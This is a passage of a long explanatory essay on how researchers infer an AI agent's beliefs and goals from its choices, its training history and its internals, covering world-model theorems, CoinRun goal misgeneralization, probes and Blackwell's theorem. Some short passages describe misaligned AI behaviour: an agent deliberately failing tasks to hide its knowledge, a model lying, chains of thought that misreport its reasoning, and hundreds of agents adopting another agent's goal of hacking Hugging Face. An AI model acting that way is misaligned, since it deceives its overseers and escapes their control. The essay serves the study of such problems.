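If the system values both cures equally, then e_V / e_B = 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so it thinks the antiviral is 1.5 times as effective as the antibiotic. If it values curing a viral infection twice as much as curing a bacterial one, the ratio is 0.75, so it thinks the antiviral is less effective. Its prescriptions are the same in both cases. If we also know that the system expects the antibiotic to cure half of bacterial infections, its estimate for the antiviral is 75% under the first assumption and 37.5% under the second.

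The ambiguity is the same as with the commuter's umbrella, where choices revealed only the product of a probability and a value. Here, though, we can test the assumption. We could offer the system two established drugs that it knows are equally effective, one for each kind of infection. If it switches between them at q = 0.5, it values the two cures equally, while if it switches at one third, it values the viral cure twice as much. Once we know how it values the cures, we can use that to infer other beliefs from its choices. The test works only if we already know what the system believes about the established drugs and if it accepts the values of q that we give it.

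### A goal with two alternatives

Richens and colleagues vary the goal and keep the environment fixed. Their agents accept goals that are sequences of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is the goal's *depth*. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might be told to either repair a machine itself or find an engineer and report the fault. A competent robot will attempt whichever is more likely to work, so its choice is evidence about the two probabilities.

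Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, sets out how the proof uses such goals as measuring instruments. Suppose a door opens with some probability p each time a robot pushes it, and then closes again. To find p from the robot's behavior, we pick a number k and give the robot a goal with two alternatives:

- raise an arm, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times; or
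- lower the arm, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The arm has no effect on the door, but its first movement shows which alternative the robot is going for. The robot can't control how often the door opens, so it does best to choose the likelier alternative. If p is 0.7, a perfect robot behaves like this:

| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | First movement |
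|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | lower the arm |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | lower the arm |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | raise the arm |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | raise the arm |

The robot starts raising its arm at k = 7, so we estimate that p is 7/10. To recover a complete world model, we would repeat this for every action and every possible result in every state.

The robot doesn't have to be perfect. At k = 6, raising the arm would give it a 35% chance of success instead of 65%, which is about 46% lower. A robot that always comes within 10% of the best achievable chance will never raise the arm in this case. It can choose wrongly only when the two alternatives are almost equally likely.

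The theorem turns this into a limit on the error:

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

- p is the true probability and p̂ is the estimate.
- n is the greatest depth of goal that the agent can handle.
- δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best achievable chance.

In the door example, each push adds two sub-goals (push the door, then get a certain result) and the arm movement adds one, so a goal with 50 pushes has a depth of 101. If p is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the estimate can be off by at most 0.07. Four times as many pushes would halve that maximum error. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) gives the same maximum error if it maintains that standard up to a depth of 901, so greater depth can make up for less skill.

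Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random behavior, and agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. The models recovered from these agents had smaller average errors, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as in the theorem. Good average performance was enough for this, even though the agents failed completely at some goals of every depth, which makes δ equal to 1 and the theorem's guarantee uninformative. The result is encouraging, although the environment was tiny and nothing in the training gave the agents a reason to pursue goals other than the ones they received.

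### What these answers leave out

Agents that pursue only immediate results reveal much less. Suppose the robot's only goals concern the next step, such as "the door is open one step from now". If it pushes instead of waiting, pushing must be at least as likely to work as waiting, but both probabilities could be close to 0 or close to 1. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can usefully limit the transition probabilities from such an agent's choices alone. With longer goals, we can compare the door's behavior with a number we choose, much as Ramsey's coin let him compare one outcome with a gamble on two others.

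Even an agent that handles long goals may know little about rare events. Suppose the door jams on one push in a thousand. With n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the theorem allows an error of 0.0047, almost five times the true probability. A robot can therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a jam as impossible. If a jam could injure someone, the robot's success with ordinary goals would not show that it knows about the danger.

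Other facts stay hidden however well the agent performs. Suppose a light and a buzzer above the door come on in the same time step. The robot can predict both, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing which one triggers the other. It would need to know this only if someone disconnected one of them. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. To find out what the robot believes about causes, an experimenter therefore has to change the environment, as in the 2024 theorem.

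### The door and the robot's opinion of it

The estimate of 0.7 describes the door. Savage's theorem, by contrast, can sometimes fit a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts completely at random, which requires no knowledge of the environment. A random agent would usually fail too often for the theorem of Richens and colleagues to apply. They prove that the robot's policy contains the information about the door, but they don't claim that the robot uses it to plan, or that it knows the probability in any deeper sense.

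Now suppose the door still opens 70% of the time but the robot starts raising its arm at k = 4. By then it has a 5% chance of success and has passed up a 95% chance, so we can learn little about the door from the theorem. But this is exactly how a robot would behave if it believed the door opens 40% of the time and did its best according to that belief.

If we assume the robot does nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers its belief, with the same limit on the error. This still assumes less than Savage did, because the robot only has to choose an action for each goal, not rank every conceivable act, and it may plan imperfectly. If the robot plans very badly, though, the method can miss things the robot knows. Examining its internal states might then reveal more, although such tests can also be circular.

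Cifuentes extends the theorem to environments that the agent can only partly observe, which include most real ones, and to agents that randomize. With a randomizing agent, the experimenter looks at which first movement is more likely. This requires δ to be below one half, because otherwise the robot could choose between the alternatives by tossing a fair coin. If it then pursued its choice as well as possible, it would always have at least half the best achievable chance of success, but its choices would contain no information about the door. Randomizing also increases the largest possible error in the estimates, from 0.07 to 0.11 with 50 pushes, p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1.

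Cifuentes also reduces what the agent must be able to do. The goal "at most 7 openings in ten pushes" can be met by any of 968 sequences of results. He proves that competence at goals with only two acceptable sequences is enough to recover a model. This makes the result relevant to agents with narrower abilities, though the number of goals they must handle still grows exponentially with depth.

A more direct method is available if the experimenter can read the agent's value estimates as well as watch its choices. Many agents trained by reinforcement learning contain a component that estimates how much reward will follow from each state and action. Suppose the robot values an open door at 10 and a shut one at 2, and counts rewards one step later at half their value. It values pushing at 3.8, and the push itself earns no reward. If p is the probability it assigns to the door being open after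 a push, then 0.5 × (10p + 2(1 − p)) = 3.8, so p is 0.7. An action with more possible results needs more equations, which we can get by giving the robot other goals. This method assumes that the estimates are consistent with each other, and it relies on more than behavior.

### Known goals and unseen conditions

We can rarely question a robot about thousands of goals. Bellot and colleagues consider a system with one known goal that has learned exactly what its decisions lead to in training, and ask what it will do when conditions change. In their medical example, the observer can't tell which of two treatments the system will choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a set level.

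The reason is a gap in the training data. Among ordinary patients, 40% already have the blood pressure that the drug produces. The drug makes no difference to them, so their outcomes are known. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment once the drug has changed their blood pressure.

| Share of all patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Already have that blood pressure and do well | 20% | 40% |
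| Have a different blood pressure and might do well on the drug | 0–60% | 0–60% |
| Would do well if everyone took the drug | 20–80% | 40–100% |

So the system may believe that B is anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than A to 80 points better. We could predict its choice only if the worst case for one treatment were better than the best case for the other. Suppose 90% of ordinary patients already had the blood pressure the drug produces. Suppose also that 80% of all ordinary patients had that blood pressure and did well on B, while 30% had it and did well on A. Then B would help 80–90% of patients on the drug and A would help 30–40%, so the system would have to choose B.

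Bellot and colleagues prove that this kind of test is exact. Whenever it fails to rule out a treatment, two world models fit everything observed but favor different treatments. Data from more environments can rule out more treatments. But if the system knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what, its past behavior doesn't rule out any treatment.

The range also widens if the system's beliefs about ordinary patients are slightly wrong. Bellot and colleagues allowed these beliefs to differ from the actual frequencies by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. B could then be up to 55 points worse than A or 88 points better.

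Some beliefs are even harder to infer. One way to define unfairness is that a patient would have done better as a member of a different social group. Bellot and colleagues show that any behavior is compatible with the system believing that being in a different group would have made no difference. Beliefs about harm can be partly inferred. In the training data, 40% of patients do well on A and 60% on B. The system can't think that B harms more than 40% of patients compared with A, because only 40% would have done well on A, but it might think that B harms no patients.

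The medical case differs from the robot and the door because of what the experimenter can vary. Giving the medical system new goals for ordinary patients wouldn't help, because the rival models make the same predictions about those patients. Watching it treat patients who take the drug would help, but by then we would no longer be predicting its behavior.

### Whose goal is it?

All of these methods take a goal from the experimenter and attribute it to the agent. This assumes that the agent understands the goal as intended, adopts it and tries to achieve it.

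A robot might correctly believe that a door opens 70% of the time but take "open" to mean "shut". If we ask whether ten pushes will produce at most k openings or more than k, it will count failures instead. It expects about three, so it starts raising its arm for "at most k" when k reaches 3. We would wrongly conclude that it believes the door opens 30% of the time. Giving it more goals won't expose the misunderstanding if it misreads all of them in the same way.

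We can tell from the robot's results, however, that something is wrong. At k = 3 it goes for at most three openings, which happen about 1% of the time. To recover only the true probability, we don't have to assume that the robot has adopted our goal, because we can count how often it succeeds. A robot that achieves our goals only to avoid being switched off encodes the same facts about the door as one whose only aim is to achieve them. This is an advantage over methods that start by assuming what the agent wants.

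The check is limited because, for most goals, we can't tell how far the robot fell short without knowing the best achievable chance of success, and we may not know that in an environment the robot understands better than we do. A goal with two opposite alternatives is an exception, because frequent failure shows that the robot should have chosen the other alternative.

Failure is also hard to interpret, because the robot may have a false belief, may have misunderstood the goal, or may be failing deliberately. Crude sabotage is easy to spot. A robot that always goes for the less likely alternative will raise its arm when k is small and lower it when k is large, and no belief about the door would make a robot that wants to succeed do that. But a robot that wanted to hide what it knows could deliberately start raising its arm at k = 3, and it would then look just like a robot with a false belief.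 Flint saw this problem in judging a deceptive machine by its bets.

An agent may also adopt the goal but care about other things. If the robot dislikes raising its arm, it will keep lowering it at values of k where it should have switched, and we will overestimate the probability it gives to the door opening. We can detect this preference by swapping the two arm movements and checking whether the estimate changes, but we can only run such a check for preferences we have thought of.

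Asking people about their goals may not avoid the problem. In *Stated, Realized, and Optimal Aiming Strategies for the Tennis Serve*, a 2026 experiment, college players named targets that were more aggressive than the best ones for them, but their actual serves were centered closer to the best targets. An observer who took the stated targets as the players' goals would think they kept missing in the same direction, while one who took winning as the goal would think they served rather well.

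AI agents can also pick up goals that no human gave them. Levine describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal from another AI agent, which was to hack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An observer who assumed the agents had only the goals humans gave them would have misjudged their beliefs. Investigators had better evidence because they could read transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

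Bellot and colleagues consider a milder mismatch, in which training gives the medical system a goal that only resembles the intended one. We want it to improve a biological marker of the disease, but it pursues health by its own standard. Suppose we know that a patient with a good marker has at least a 90% chance of being healthy by that standard. For patients on the blood pressure drug, we can then conclude only that the system rates B somewhere between 64 points worse and 82 points better than A. If we know nothing about how the two standards are related, the limits are 100 points each way, so we can't tell from the system's behavior in training which treatment it will prefer.

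## Can training history or internal structure settle what a machine's goal is?

Methods that infer a machine's beliefs from an assumed goal give wrong answers if the machine is pursuing a different goal. The machine's training record and program give an engineer evidence about its goal that an onlooker lacks.

### What a state is for

Whyte used reinforcement to fix the content of a few basic desires. *Teleosemantics* applies a similar idea to mental content in general. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, such theories hold that a state's content depends at least partly on functions, in the sense that secreting melatonin is a function of the pineal gland. Their defenders usually define a thing's function as what natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. Ruth Millikan developed such a theory in 1984. Fred Dretske's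 1988 version relies more on individual learning, in which an internal state comes to control a movement because of what the state indicates.

*Teleosemantics* (2016) explains Millikan's approach with a monkey's call. One monkey calls, and how the others respond determines what the call means. For example, if they climb trees, and climbing helps them survive when a leopard is near, the call means that a leopard is near. This is much like Ramsey's account of the chicken and the caterpillars, except that it uses past survival instead of present desires, so it doesn't require saying what the monkeys want.

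One way to use a machine's training history is to take its training objective as its goal. For an agent that learns by reinforcement, this is the reward function its programmers wrote. Butlin argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that systems trained this way are agents, while systems trained by supervised learning (on examples with correct answers) are not. Both learn to respond selectively to their inputs, which is enough to meet Dretske's criteria. But only reinforcement learning depends on what an output achieves, so only it produces systems that exploit how their outputs affect later inputs.

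Training history can settle a case that Stalnaker's causal tie left open. A robot turns toward every parcel it sees, either because it seeks parcels or because it is trying to avoid them with its camera cable plugged in backwards. Suppose records show that its training rewarded it for staying away from parcels, and that the cable was plugged in correctly at the time. Then the memory state that now occurs when a parcel is on the left has the function of indicating a parcel on the right. The robot therefore wants to avoid parcels but has a false belief about where they are.

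### An agent that runs past the coin

This verdict is easy to accept because the training clearly distinguished seeking from avoiding. Training often leaves other distinctions open.

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin at the right. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the original game, in which hitting an obstacle kills the character and the coin is the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on varied levels that always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

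Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent keeps its capabilities in new circumstances but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

An agent that ignores the coin can still run into it by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. So even a success rate above half is little evidence that getting the coin was the agent's goal.

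When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

### Does it want the end, or expect the coin there?

Langosco and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's goal. Their formal definition uses a calculation by Orseau and colleagues that compares descriptions of a system as an agent with descriptions of it as a device. In a small grid world, a policy that went to where the target used to be had a 99.99% probability of being an agent. A policy that had memorized one route, and got stuck when its starting point moved, had a probability of about 7%. The calculation can therefore distinguish a policy that pursues the wrong target from one that can no longer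 pursue any target. But the agent descriptions differ only in their reward functions, so they don't include an agent that wants the right target but is wrong about where it is.

The CoinRun agent might have the coin as its goal and believe that the coin is at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues mention that an agent might not recognize the coin in an unfamiliar position. The table gives the predictions of three explanations for three test levels.

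| Test level | Wants to go right | Wants coins and recognizes them anywhere | Wants coins but recognizes them only beside an end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in plain view halfway along | runs past it | takes it | runs past it |
| No coin at the right end | stays there | turns back | turns back |
| Start in the middle, with a coin and end wall on the left and neither on the right | goes right | goes left | goes left |

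The published experiments give evidence about the first two rows. The agents generally ran past visible coins, which counts against the middle explanation. In *CoinRun*, the standard agent stayed stuck where another agent went back for the coin. The second agent used a different algorithm and had kept learning in the test levels, though without reward information there. This favors the explanation that the standard agent wants to go right.

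The second test is less informative than it looks because Langosco and colleagues used feedforward networks, which have no memory from one step to the next. Such an agent might want the coin and turn back from the empty end, but once the wall was out of sight, it would have no record of having been there and would head right again. The test would be more informative with an agent that has memory. The third test would help with either kind of agent because it moves the coin together with its usual surroundings.

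Langosco and colleagues also tried an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. This shows that the agent wasn't aiming for the wall itself. It doesn't rule out a false belief, because an agent that expected the coin to be further on would do the same.

An agent that wants to go right behaves the same in every level of the game as one that wants coins and is certain, whatever it sees, that the coin is to the right. But if nothing the agent sees could change this certainty, it is hard to see why we should call it a belief. We could just as well treat it as part of the agent's goal.

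### Two rewards and one network

If the training objective settled the agent's goal, we wouldn't need these tests. Training rewarded the agent for getting the coin, so its goal would be to get the coin, and running past it would be a mistake.

Two different reward functions can produce the same network. Suppose one programmer rewards the agent for touching the coin, and another gives the same reward for reaching the place where the coin always stands during training. If they use the same levels and random numbers, the agents receive the same rewards at the same steps, so the trained networks are identical. If the training objective is the goal, one network's goal is to get the coin and the other's is to reach the end of the level. When somebody moves the coin, the first network fails and the second succeeds, although they have the same weights and make the same moves.

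A defender of teleosemantics can accept this result. Touching a coin did cause the first network's rewards, and physically identical states can have different functions, as with Dennett's soft-drink machine in Panama. But the difference between the two reward functions never affected either network, so it can't help us predict what either will do. We learn from it only what each programmer would count as success.

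Philosophers have long debated whether selection gives a state one definite function. In *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, Kingsbury lists indeterminacy of function among the common objections to teleological theories and argues that the details of Millikan's theory answer it. Even if those details answer it for animals, using such a theory to pick the coin as the goal here would mean relying on a difference that left no trace in the network.

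A related objection involves Swampman, a perfect copy of a person that forms by chance in a swamp. Swampman has no history of selection, so on a history-based account he seems to have no thoughts about anything. *Teleosemantics & Swampman* replies that we can still understand his thoughts as optimized to match the world, much as a desire to win explains a chess grandmaster's moves. This seems right, but it requires judging what a system is optimized for from its present state, which we hoped to avoid by using history. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead ground goals in how an autonomous system maintains itself. Their account suits organisms better than a CoinRun network, which does nothing to maintain itself.

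The online essay *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a success metric, which scores an agent during training, from a target state, which the agent learns to pursue. Nobody can write a target state directly into a trained agent. Levine, in September 2026, likewise warns that agents often do not adopt their reward function as their goal, citing experiments by Langosco and colleagues. He adds that a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance.

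Training history can still narrow the possibilities. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Someone who knew that keys were scarce in training could have suspected this. The result of a maze experiment was harder to predict. The researchers trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in the rewards had favored color over shape.

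### Solving for beliefs and desires from the program

If training history leaves several possible goals, we might find the actual one inside the machine. Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem of interpreting Karl to computers. The task is now to work out a machine's *propositional attitudes*, such as believing, wanting or giving some probability to a proposition, from computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, along with relevant facts about its surroundings.

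Chalmers stresses that finding a system's concepts isn't enough, because a system whose concepts of killing and of humans are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding a whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a certain group as often being denied loans might believe that this happens or have it as a goal.

He proposes a long-term challenge called *thought logging*, which is to build a system that records another system's attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. We could use such a log to answer the question about CoinRun, since it would list either a goal of going right, or a goal of getting the coin along with a judgment about where the coin is.

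To write the log, we need principles that connect computation with content. Chalmers divides the main candidates into two families. According to information principles, a state represents what it correlates with under relevant conditions. According to use principles, it represents what the reasoning and behavior it drives are directed at. He thinks information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts, and that use principles often leave the content indeterminate. The definition of desire that Stalnaker considered is a use principle, and we can use it to identify a system's desires only if we already know its beliefs.

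Existing methods detect beliefs more easily than goals. A *probe* is a classifier that researchers train to tell from a network's activity whether some proposition is true. To train it, they must already know the truth. Chalmers sees no obvious way to extend probes to goals without independent information about what those goals are. Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features, have found features for concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge, but it isn't clear that they find attitudes such as beliefs and goals.

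A chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering, is written in sentences and sometimes states goals. But Chalmers cites evidence that these texts often misreport why a model gave its answer. Levine adds that newer models are increasingly able to reason without writing one.

The CoinRun agents have a component that seems suited to identifying their goal. In training, a *critic*, which estimates future reward, was used to teach an *actor*, which chooses the moves. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images of the game. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no significant difference. With the permeable wall, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor went straight through. We would infer the goal of being at the wall from the critic, going right from the actor,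 and getting the coin from the reward function. The actor's goal is the most useful for prediction because the actor chooses the moves, while the critic only helps to train it.

### When does an internal state count as a belief?

A correlation between a network's activity and some fact is easy to find and may mean little. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for treating a representation in a language model as something like a belief. Roughly, they are:

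- *Accuracy*: the representation mostly matches the truth, on matters where we would expect the model to know it.
- *Coherence*: it fits together logically, so that a high value for a statement goes with a low value for its negation.
- *Uniformity*: it works in the same way across different subjects.
- *Use*: the model relies on it in producing its output.

Herrmann and Levinstein draw on experiments to show the limitations of using various criteria in isolation to decide whether a model's internal state counts as a belief. Two of the criteria, accuracy and coherence, resemble the two requirements of Davidson's principle of charity, applied to an internal state instead of a whole person. A third, use, concerns how the state affects the model's actions, which again raises the question of what the model is trying to do.

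Suppose a language model has an internal state that is on for true statements and off for false ones. If we ask whether Paris is in France and switch the state off, a model that aims to answer truthfully will change its answer from yes to no, while one that aims to mislead will change its answer from no to yes. Either change shows that the model uses the state, even if we don't know its goal. But the change alone doesn't show whether the state stands for "true" or "false", because a misleading model whose state stands for "false" would behave the same way as a truthful model whose state stands for "true".

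We can decide between these interpretations by checking the state's accuracy. If the state is on for true statements across many subjects, we can take it to mean "true" and then use the model's answers to find out whether it is being truthful. This improves on observing only the model's behavior, where a wrong answer could come from a false belief or a lie.

The method still assumes that the model is mostly right, and we can check its accuracy only on statements whose truth we know. In the diamond example from Christiano and colleagues, a state could pass this check if it tracked what a human watching the camera would believe. It would also pass the test of use if the system relied on it to answer.

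### Editing a belief and watching what changes

Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing that representation. Chalmers describes a 2023 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello. They found activity in the network that encoded which squares held black or white pieces. When they changed the activity for a square from "black" to "white", the network made moves more appropriate to a white piece there.

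In an earlier experiment that Chalmers describes, Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The edited model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. One edit therefore changed the model's behavior in two tasks, as we would expect if both relied on one belief. But the edited model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", so the stored fact seems to be available to some tasks and not others.

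Richens and colleagues warn that using such tests to establish that an agent has a world model "risks circular reasoning". Their argument has three steps:

1. To pass the test, the agent must change its behavior after the edit as if the world itself had changed.
2. This means that it must perform well, by the standard of some goal, in the situation the edit describes.
3. By the 2024 theorem of Richens and Everitt, assuming that the agent will adapt in this way amounts to assuming that it has a causal world model.

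The objection is strong against anyone who assumes consistent adaptation to prove that agents have world models. It is weaker against the Othello experiment, where the researchers observed the adaptation rather than assuming it. The network could have ignored the edit or started making nonsensical moves, but it did neither.

But they needed a standard for appropriate moves. The rules of Othello supply one, but an unfamiliar machine may not come with rules. Suppose the robot turns left at the fork when a register reads 0, and turns right when we change the register to 1. The robot may want the parcel and now believe it is on the right, or it may want to avoid the parcel and now believe it is on the left. An edit that led to no sensible change in behavior would be ambiguous too, because an agent might represent the parcel's position accurately but plan too badly to respond sensibly.

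Richens and colleagues also point out that, because researchers train a probe on examples they have labeled, it may be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together. A successful edit helps with this, because the probe takes no part in choosing the agent's moves. Probes also typically recover the present state of the world, such as the position of the pieces, and not what the agent expects its actions to lead to.

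### Who labels the parts?

Even a complete copy of the program might not say which part is the goal. Stuart Armstrong made this argument in 2020 in *Learning human preferences*, which distinguishes three levels of knowledge about an agent:

- *Black-box* knowledge is knowledge of its policy.
- *White-box* knowledge is knowledge of the algorithm that produces the policy.
- *Structured white-box* knowledge adds labels that say what each part of the algorithm does, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

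Many algorithms can produce the same policy, and even a single algorithm can fit many sets of labels. A diagram might show observations feeding into two boxes, labeled "beliefs" and "preferences", which both feed into a third that chooses actions. We could swap the two labels without changing any of the arrows. We could also redraw the boxes so that the first two merely pass signals along and the action selector does everything else. This is almost the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's no-reward explanation, and a preference for simple diagrams would favor it because it doesn't have to specify where the boundaries between the parts lie.

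Armstrong proposes to solve this by adding assumptions about what beliefs and preferences are like. One is that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. Under this assumption, the CoinRun agent's fixed expectation about coins would count as a preference. But the assumption works badly for an agent that takes instructions. A delivery robot might receive a new destination every minute in a building that never changes, so its goals would change faster than its beliefs.

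The language agents that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss store their observations, plans and goals as English sentences in a memory file, and the program that runs the agent determines how those sentences affect its plans. It would be unreasonable to interpret a sentence beginning "You desire that" as a belief. However, the sentences affect behavior only through a language model, which may have tendencies that the file doesn't record.

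Critics in the discussion of *Learning human preferences* reply that good programs already divide into reusable parts, which makes them shorter. One gives the example of hockey teams switching ends at the start of the second period. This is much easier to describe if we separate what a team is trying to do from the rest of its play, because only the target changes, while the players' skills and knowledge of the rules stay the same. One response is that the most compact way to divide a program may not separate preferences from everything else. Another commenter suggests that preferences may be something onlookers infer from several parts of the program, rather than a part themselves.

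The critics' reply is stronger when a machine uses the same internal state in different tasks. Suppose we can instruct a robot to fetch a parcel, avoid it or report where it is. One register changes when the parcel moves, and the robot uses that register in all three tasks. Another changes only when we give a new instruction. It makes sense to call the first a belief and the second a goal. If we swapped the labels, we would have to say that the robot's goal changes whenever the parcel moves, and that its beliefs about the world change whenever we give it a new instruction.

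This identifies which register holds the belief, but not what the belief is. We could still say that the robot always has the parcel's position backwards and always tries to do the opposite of what we ask. To rule this out, we need Stalnaker's causal tie, which lets us read the belief from the register and then infer the goal from the robot's movements. We don't have to choose the goal in advance, but we need a separable register and a way to tell normal conditions from faults.

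Trained networks may not have such a register. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that goals and world models shape each other, with goals helping to determine which distinctions an agent represents. Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training required it to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues mapped which parts of the image raised the critic's estimates, and found that the end wall did so at least as much as the coin. If the network has one representation for both, there may be no answer to whether its goal is the coin or the end of the level. Training it further on a few levels with the coin elsewhere would probably teach it the difference, but would also change the agent we were trying to examine.

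## Is there a measure of knowledge that favors no goal?

If neither a machine's training nor its internal structure determines its goal, we could try to measure its knowledge without choosing a goal. One proposal is to ask how useful the machine's information would be for every possible goal, not just the one it has.

The example of the medieval smith in the discussion of *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* suggests how this could work. The smith's ignorance limits what he can do. Suppose he has two kinds of iron and two ways of heating it. If he can tell the kinds apart, he can follow any of four rules for heating them. If he can't, he can follow only the two that heat all the iron the same way. In the original comment, someone hands him a piece of paper whose symbols depend on what the iron is made of. With the paper, he can also follow the other two rules, whether he wants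 to make good plows or ruin them.

### Blackwell's theorem

In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), the statistician David Blackwell studied when one source of information is better than another, whatever the goal. A source, which he calls an experiment, produces signals with probabilities that depend on the state of the world. One source is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, someone using the first could achieve anything they could achieve with the second. This covers every goal because a decision problem can attach any payoffs to any actions.

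Another way to compare sources doesn't mention goals. Source β is a *garbling* of source α if we can produce β's signals by adding noise to α's:

β(y | s) = Σ_x K(y | x) · α(x | s)

- α(x | s) is the probability that α gives signal x in state s, and β(y | s) is the same for β and signal y.
- K(y | x) is the probability of replacing signal x with signal y. It doesn't depend on s, because whoever adds the noise sees only the signal.

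Blackwell's theorem is that α is at least as useful as β for every decision maker exactly when β is a garbling of α. In 1951 Blackwell proved that a garbling is never more useful than the original, but he proved the converse only for two possible states. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to sources with finitely many signals, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof that didn't require finitely many signals.

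A garbling β of α can't be more useful than α, because someone who has α can add the noise themselves and then follow any plan that works with β. They will do as well as they would have done with β, whatever their goal.

To prove the converse, we show that if β isn't a garbling of α, at least one goal favors β. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* sketches the geometric argument in a more general form. We can describe each way of behaving that α makes possible by the probability of every action in every state. These behaviors form a convex set, because someone can toss a coin to choose between two plans. A person with β could announce each signal they see, and because no noise turns α into β, this behavior lies outside the set. A flat surface must then separate it from the set. We can turn the coefficients of that surface into payoffs for each action in each state, and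 with those payoffs the person with β does better than anyone with α.

*A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* shows that the theorem holds even if we fix the available actions and the starting probabilities and vary only the utility function. Varying goals is therefore enough to detect any difference between sources that matters to some decision maker.

### Two tests and two forecasts

Suppose one medical test is right 90% of the time and another is right 70% of the time, whether or not the patient is ill. If we reverse a random quarter of the first test's results, it will be right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. The second test is therefore a garbling of the first, and nobody has a reason to prefer its results. We can't turn the second test's results into the first's by processing them. If half the patients are ill, someone who earns a point for each correct diagnosis averages 0.9 points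 with the first test and at most 0.7 with the second, however they process its results.

The better test is at least as useful for every goal, but it isn't always more useful. If 1% of people have the disease, a positive result on the 90% test raises the probability of illness to about 8%. A surgeon who operates only when illness is more likely than not would ignore both tests.

Suppose one weather forecast always predicts rain correctly but contains no information about wind, and another always predicts wind correctly but contains no information about rain. A commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella will prefer the rain forecast, while someone who wants to fly a kite will prefer the wind forecast. Neither is a garbling of the other, so Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank them. Blackwell's order is therefore *partial*, meaning that it leaves some pairs unranked. *The Theorems of Dr. David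 Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) correctly describes it as an objective criterion for when more information is unambiguously better, but many pairs of sources don't meet that criterion.

Some pairs of sources have no ranking even though both are about the same event. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the example of two systems that estimate the probability that an image shows a blast, an immature white blood cell that can be a sign of cancer. Half the images show one. A selective system gives a probability of 0% or 100% for a third of the images, always correctly, and 50% for the rest. A steady system gives either 21% or 79% for every image. Both systems' probabilities match the actual frequencies, and the two are tied on the usual statistical measure of how well forecasts separate images with a blast from those without.

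Suppose a doctor intervenes whenever the probability of a blast is above some threshold t. Intervening gains 1 − t if the image shows a blast and loses t if it doesn't.

| Threshold | Average gain with the selective system | Average gain with the steady system |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.292 | 0.269 |
| 1/2 | 0.083 | 0.144 |

At the lower threshold, missing a blast is much worse than intervening needlessly. A doctor with the steady system takes no action on the 21% images, so misses some blasts, while a doctor with the selective system misses none. At the higher threshold, the selective system does not help with two thirds of the images. The paper concludes that such pairs cannot be ranked independently of context.

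### From an order to a number

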